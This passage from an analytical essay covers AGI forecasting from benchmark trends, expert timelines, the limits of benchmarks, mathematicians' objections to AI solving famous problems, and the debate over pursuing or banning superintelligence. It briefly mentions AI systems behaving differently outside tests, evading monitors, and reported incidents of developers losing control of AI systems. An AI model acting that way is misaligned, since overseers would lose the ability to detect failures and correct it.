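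But with only 13 models, the two lines could have other explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary one. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up with work it had already done, and the line will flatten once that backlog runs out. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape may be a measurement error. It calls this unlikely but notes that OpenAI's sample of text was small.

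Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about why the loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model could then predict text much better without improving as much on tests that reward long reasoning.

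A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have made a large mistake in the opposite direction, by missing the rise in test scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Kaplan still considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength at the end of pretraining.

### Why does an expert panel say 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance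 by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The definition doesn't explain the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will meet a higher standard, beating top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give a 35% to 65% chance that this happens before 2028. Combining the panel's medians gives only about a 20% chance that AI will meet the lower standard by 2039.

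The survey's timing explains only part of the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but that report moved Kokotajlo's forecast by perhaps a year or two, not by twenty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the AI researchers surveyed study AI rather than forecasting. This is a good reason to distrust their exact dates, but it isn't enough to explain the gap, because the superforecasters here gave almost the same answer as the experts.

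The panel's question included some delays that the AI Futures Project leaves out. A system must be on sale and affordable, and most panellists must agree that it qualifies. Questions about what a panel will later believe can also confuse people. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier result after a reader pointed out an error of this kind.

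Most of the remaining gap probably comes from two assumptions. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, and each resulting improvement to speed it up further. Without this feedback, progress depends on ordinary growth in computing power and human effort, and the forecast date is years later. The group also assumes that skills developers can train with automatic checking will soon extend to judgement, or that automated researchers will find another way to train judgement. A forecaster who expects every occupation to need its own data, testing and practice has good reason to choose a date decades away.

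The panel's near-term forecasts suggest that it may be too cautious. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a Claude Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon to take until 2030. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from the May result to eight hours by early 2027. The panel could still be right that automating every profession will take much longer, even if it is wrong about METR's software tasks.

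### Rules for using scores in a forecast

The errors above suggest some practical rules.

- **Work in log-odds, and admit when there is no trend.** Steinhardt's forecasters had one useful data point for MATH. With so little data, a forecaster should give a range wide enough to include both a standstill and a jump past 50%.
- **Choose a milestone that someone will have a reason to check.** Metaculus tied its question to a discontinued prize and an old video game. A forecast about what clients will pay AI to do is more likely to get a clear answer.
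- **Change the tasks, the starting year and the axis, and publish every date that results.** METR's figures put a month-long horizon anywhere from February 2027 to July 2028. A single date would hide that range.
- **Look for a claimed acceleration on tests that stayed the same.** A bend that appears only after new benchmarks enter an index may come from the benchmarks.
- **Count independent sources of data, not methods.** Five extrapolations from one company's figures may all fail for the same reason.
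- **Forecast the score and its consequences separately.** Someone could give a 90% chance that a model will complete month-long programming tasks by 2028, and a 30% chance that companies will then need far fewer programmers. Multiplying the two gives 27% for both, and a critic can see which number to dispute.
- **Date the evidence and set a time to revise the forecast.** New models made both Cotra's January forecast and the panel's horizon forecast look too low within weeks.

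## Is superintelligence through reasoning tests a sound aim for research?

Whether anyone should try to build superintelligence is a separate question from when it will arrive. The aim of reaching it through reasoning tests combines an end, superintelligence, with a means, competition on hard problems with checkable answers. People can accept either without the other. A company that sells software to chemists may train its models on reasoning tests without wanting to surpass humanity at anything else. Jakub Pachocki leads research at a company that wants superintelligence, but he would rather compare models by how well they predict text than by exam results.

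### Which companies want to build it?

In *Our new blog for science* (November 2026), OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That July, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, says safe superintelligence is its only goal and product. In November 2025, Microsoft set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people.

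Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in an October 2024 essay as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems. That is close to superintelligence by most definitions.

Companies list benchmark scores in launch announcements to show their progress, and in 2026 they began to use famous mathematical problems in the same way. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had also resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. A foundation offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's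 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes a race among AI companies to solve the best-known problems and so demonstrate what their models can do.

None of these mission statements specifies a score that would count as success, so a company can present almost any impressive result as a step towards its aim.

### How flawed tests can drive progress

When every laboratory runs the same tests, buyers and rivals can compare their claims. A shared test can also expose the shortcomings of a whole field, as the speech benchmark of 1987 did, and a low score shows developers where to work. Because a program can check the answers, tasks of this kind can supply rewards for training.

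Benchmarks worked very well despite their faults, which is harder to explain. Hardt, quoted in Quanta Magazine, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the basic recipe. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and compete to rank highest on the test set. According to statistical theory, they should lock the test set away, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model to raise its test score will partly fit it to accidents of that sample. Instead, researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them many times.

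His explanation is that rankings survive this treatment much better than scores do. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Models that rank high on it also tend to rank high on ImageNet, which has far larger and more varied pictures. Researchers then built ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, changed even between similar datasets.

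A benchmark that ranks models reliably is enough for progress, even if its scores are badly inflated, because a developer choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to a model, half of which help and half of which do equal harm, and the benchmark scores the better version higher 80% of the time. The team keeps 40 helpful changes and 10 harmful ones, for a net gain of 30 helpful changes, while choosing at random would have left the model about where it started.

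This defence is weaker for language models. Developers train them on different material, so a worse model may rank higher because its training included more preparation for the test. Rankings of language models also combine results from many tests, which Hardt warns makes them fragile. For example, suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. If we add up their places, A gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins with the lower total. Now suppose we add two weaker models, which finish behind both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

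Hardt sees a further difficulty when models become better than the people who grade them. Developers can have one model judge another and use a few human grades to correct the judge's bias. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

ARC Prize says its tests steer researchers towards new methods as well as ranking existing ones. There is some evidence for this. Making language models larger barely raised their scores on the early puzzles, so entrants turned to test-time training and tiny recursive networks. Many of them chose these problems because of the test and its prizes. The claim is less convincing for commercial reasoning models. These also improved at mathematics and programming, where developers had their own strong reasons to want progress, so they would probably exist without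 ARC.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues doubt that the ARC approach does more good than harm. They think it becomes another leaderboard to compete on, with extra media attention.

### What easy grading leaves out

The main objection to competing on reasoning tests is that work with checkable answers draws effort away from other work. Mathematicians raised it in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that researchers may choose questions because AI can handle them, rather than because the answers would deepen understanding. It also says, according to The Next Web, that companies are drawn to mathematics because computers can check formal proofs automatically.

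A small model shows how a score can rise while a product gets worse. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers. Of these, c work on skills with checkable answers and u work on everything else, such as judgement and clear explanation. The test score is proportional to √c. Users need both kinds of skill, so the value of the product to them is

value = √(c × u)

With five researchers on each side, the value is 5. If the laboratory moves four researchers to the checkable side, the score rises by 34%, from √5 to √9, but the value falls by 40%, from 5 to 3.

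Training on mathematics can improve some other skills, which makes the loss smaller than in the model, because the model leaves out any help that progress on one side gives the other. But so far there is no sign that judgement about research ideas improves along with mathematics scores.

Companies have begun to test more practical skills. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced LifeVal, which covers everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork, and BioBasicsBench, whose 100 tasks include interpreting raw data from biology experiments. How much these tests reduce the problem depends on whether developers put as much effort into them as into proving famous theorems.

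### The Fields medallists' declaration

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. They say the push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

The medallists argue that in the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then gave talks about the idea, simplified it and connected it to earlier work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a good sign of new understanding, which they consider the real goal. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of the process. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. The medallists fear that if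 companies keep collecting solutions at this rate, they will use up problems that would have trained students and produced ideas.

The medallists also object to rushed announcements made before anyone has properly written up the methods or credited earlier work. They worry that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to look after them.

They concede that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics and could enhance and speed up genuine study. They write that whether it helps or harms the subject will depend largely on the people who control it. So they object only to a particular way of using AI. Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. According to Howlett, he now sees companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

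In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that there is a crisis but rejects the claim that problem-solving is only a proxy. Some mathematicians want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that its motives are wrong. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him in class. His example partly supports the medallists, because he would have had no reason to try if a machine had given him the proof.

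Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a sharper criticism by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers. Doğan argues that they can hardly blame machines for efficiently producing the output their own system rewards. This is a fair criticism of universities, but it doesn't answer the medallists, since universities and AI developers could both be rewarding the wrong thing.

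### How the laboratories replied

In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, if AI solves a celebrated problem easily, this shows that the problem was never as hard as people thought. He adds that few people miss finding longitude by hand now that satellites do it better.

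Some results are useful before anyone understands them. In October OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis implies that, for certain logic problems, the number of steps any program needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many theorems in computer science take the form "if the hypothesis is true, this task is slow". Once researchers know the hypothesis is false, those theorems no longer give them a reason to think the tasks are slow, even if they can't follow the disproof. But the longitude comparison has a weakness. A navigator needs only the position from the satellite, while a mathematician often wants the method, because it may solve the next problem.

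OpenAI officially responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the nine members take no payment and that companies are free to ignore them. Hairer, who had signed the declaration, joined partly because he thought mathematicians couldn't complain about bad releases if they refused to say what a good one would be.

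The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, it recommends that they

- cite earlier work and write each proof as a normal paper
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
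- explain how they chose the problems, and how many comparable ones their models failed to solve
- help to pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it
- stop using the results as marketing.

Without the number of failures, outsiders can't tell whether a hundred solutions came from 120 attempts or from 10,000.

On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), formed the previous month, called this "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Three weeks later OpenAI described three new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. AGMAI objected to the staged release. Its statement, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, asked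 for everyone to have the same access and said the group saw no scientific reason for further delay.

OpenAI accepted much of the medallists' case when it called its proofs raw data, acknowledging that a correct proof is not yet scientific understanding. It also changed how it releases results, but it did not grant the advisory group's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

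The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and raises questions about credit and access to the tools. A university department that must pay a company for the best mathematical tools may find these questions as pressing as the philosophical ones.

### Is general intelligence the wrong goal?

The medallists criticise how companies pursue their aim, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the aim itself. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Most of their arguments apply at least as well to superintelligence.

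The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use a word as if they agreed on its meaning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, yet Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two definitions could easily give different dates for the arrival of AGI. This is a reason to state a definition, but not to abandon the goal, since doctors pursue health even though people disagree about what it means.

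Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a vague goal encourages bad science. Researchers can run experiments that could not disprove their hypothesis, or explore freely and then present what they find as a confirmed hypothesis. Both faults are common, but the review of 445 benchmarks found unclear definitions in work on all sorts of abilities, so AGI can't be the main cause. Testing whether it makes matters worse would require comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer only examples.

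Their stronger argument is that no one can define intelligence without making value judgements. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, leaves out the skill of a daughter who cares for her father without pay. No formula can determine how much that skill should count compared with algebra. Researchers can't avoid this choice, but they can explain it openly.

The "goal lottery" is the danger that a field adopts its goals because of luck or money. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand. This example supports the recommendation to spread money across many approaches. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go too far when they say that chasing top benchmark scores has no scientific or engineering justification. Hardt's evidence shows that researchers who chased scores on ImageNet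 found designs that also worked better on other pictures.

By "generality debt" they mean that developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. This argument is now partly out of date. General-purpose models prove theorems and design proteins, so developers were able to build very useful systems without choosing the uses first. The safety argument has become more serious. An engineer can test a lift under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system meant to do anything anywhere.

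Finally, they object that a few wealthy companies set the goals, and that the people affected and experts in other fields have little say. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics wrote a year later. The complaint is justified, but dropping the word AGI wouldn't resolve it, because most universities still couldn't afford the computing power.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and involving more people in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions could make AGI a sound goal. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. By their own first argument, this goal is not much better than AGI, since people disagree at least as much about what benefits humanity. They hope public deliberation could produce an answer that people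 accept as legitimate, which is possible but slow.

Their case against making AGI the field's only guiding goal is strong, but it is much weaker against letting some researchers pursue AGI as one goal among others, provided they define it.

### The call for a prohibition

Other opponents think superintelligence could be a disastrous goal even if it is a clear one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control. The dangers they cite range from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom to human extinction.

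Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The number and variety of signatories are evidence of wide concern, but not of the scientific consensus they ask for.

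The signatories write that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and they want to prohibit only systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That boundary would be hard to enforce, because no existing test can show that an AI has crossed it, and by the time one could, somebody would have built the system. A law would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing used in training or the capability limits that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. People who want to prohibit superintelligence therefore need good measurements as much as those who want to build it.

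Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. A common argument for this view is that careful developers would obey a ban while careless ones carried on in secret or in other countries. That danger depends on how well governments could detect large training runs, so the argument is strong against one country stopping alone but weaker against a treaty with inspections.

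### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of this aim mostly cite its potential benefits for science and medicine. OpenAI calls faster discovery one of the most impactful ways to pursue its mission. Amodei suggests in an essay that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He acknowledges that factors other than intelligence also limit progress, such as how fast cells and animals grow and how long clinical trials take.

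Scientists who use AI are optimistic too. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT, reports that 68% used it to develop research ideas and that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 98% figure probably overstates support among scientists in general, because people who already use a product are likely to think well of it. It also concerns AI that helps scientists, which nearly all the critics accept. The medallists and the organisers of the Statement both expect benefits from such tools.

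Supporters can still argue that delay has a price. About 10 million people die of cancer each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, so that each year of delay costs 10 million lives. The world has about 8.3 billion people. A year's delay would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by

10 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0012

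or 0.12 percentage points. If someone thinks the total risk is one in a thousand, no delay can be worth that price. If someone thinks it is 10%, a year's delay needs to remove only about one eightieth of it. The calculation counts only people alive today and ignores every benefit except a cure for cancer, but it helps to locate the disagreement. Both sides value medicine. They differ about how large the risk is, and about whether a year of extra work would reduce it.

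Supporters may add that nobody can build the useful tools without the general ability. OpenAI's protein designs came from general-purpose models, and a company that improves reasoning for medical research also improves it for everything else. This argument has grown stronger as general models have caught up with specialised ones. Even so, a hospital can use a model that reasons well about biology without giving it money, internet access or permission to act unsupervised.

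### Narrower aims

Protein research shows how competition can serve a specific use. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have sent entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. Entrants predict the shapes, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with predictions that often came close to experimental accuracy, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A higher score meant a more accurate predicted structure, which was what biologists wanted. Few goals have such a good test, but those that do are well suited to competition.

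Another option is to build very capable systems that don't act on their own. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who also signed the Statement, and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI". It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or to check whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm. But someone could connect Scientist AI to software that acts on its answers, so its safety depends partly on who controls it.

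Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports continued development of advanced models but proposes more legal control over it. Governments would test the most advanced models before release, and the law would limit the most dangerous capabilities. The paper cites several incidents in the previous six months in which developers lost control of AI systems. Microsoft has its own superintelligence team, so at least one company that wants superintelligence also thinks companies shouldn't decide alone how to pursue it.

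### Comparing the aims

Four questions help to compare these positions: can anyone measure progress, would improving on that measure bring about what people want, would people notice a failure, and what does the aim neglect or put at risk?

| Aim | Measuring progress | Does a better score bring what people want? | Noticing failure | Neglected or at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through reasoning tests | Good on checkable problems, poor for judgement | Often in mathematics and programming, doubtful elsewhere | Easy for a wrong answer, hard for bad advice that sounds right | Skills that are hard to grade, human understanding, human control |
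| AI for specific uses | Good where experiments or users supply the answer | Usually, if the test resembles the use | Fairly easy | Needs that nobody pays for, discoveries that need broad ability |
| Human understanding of mathematics | Poor, since talks and textbooks take years | No good score exists | Slow, perhaps a generation | Results that AI could supply sooner |
| Capable AI under firm human control | Partial, through tests of monitoring and shutdown | Uncertain, since a system may behave differently outside the test | Hard if the system can evade its monitors | Speed, and tasks that need independence |
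| Prohibition until it is safe | Poor, since nobody has defined the consensus | No score exists | Hard if a developer works in secret | Medical and scientific benefits |

AI for specific uses does best on the first three questions, because real-world results keep showing where the measure is wrong. A drug that doesn't work fails its trial whatever score the model got. The drawback of this aim is that a funder who backed only uses that were well defined in advance would have turned down much of the research behind today's general models.

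The medallists' aim is hard to measure, but that is a poor reason to reject it. If people gave up every goal that lacks a good score, they would cause the crowding out that the medallists fear. Mathematicians could more easily hold companies to this aim, however, if they said what evidence of understanding they want, such as an independent expert who can explain a proof and use its method on another problem.

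Reasoning tests are a good guide for research toward superintelligence only while developers stay with problems whose answers can be checked. Beyond those problems, the scores become less informative and the possible harm grows. When a weak model gives bad advice, someone who knows better usually catches it. Nobody could do that for a system that surpasses every expert, so its developers need another way to detect failure before they build it. Research on control and monitoring has to provide one, but competition for higher reasoning scores gives companies little reason to fund that research.

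Reasoning tests are therefore a sound way to improve skills whose results people can check, and they can contribute to any aim in the table except the prohibition. But they are not enough to guide research towards superintelligence. A company pursuing superintelligence could partly answer this objection by publishing, before each large training run, what it expects the new model to make possible outside the tests, which signs of failure it will look for, and which of those signs would make it stop.
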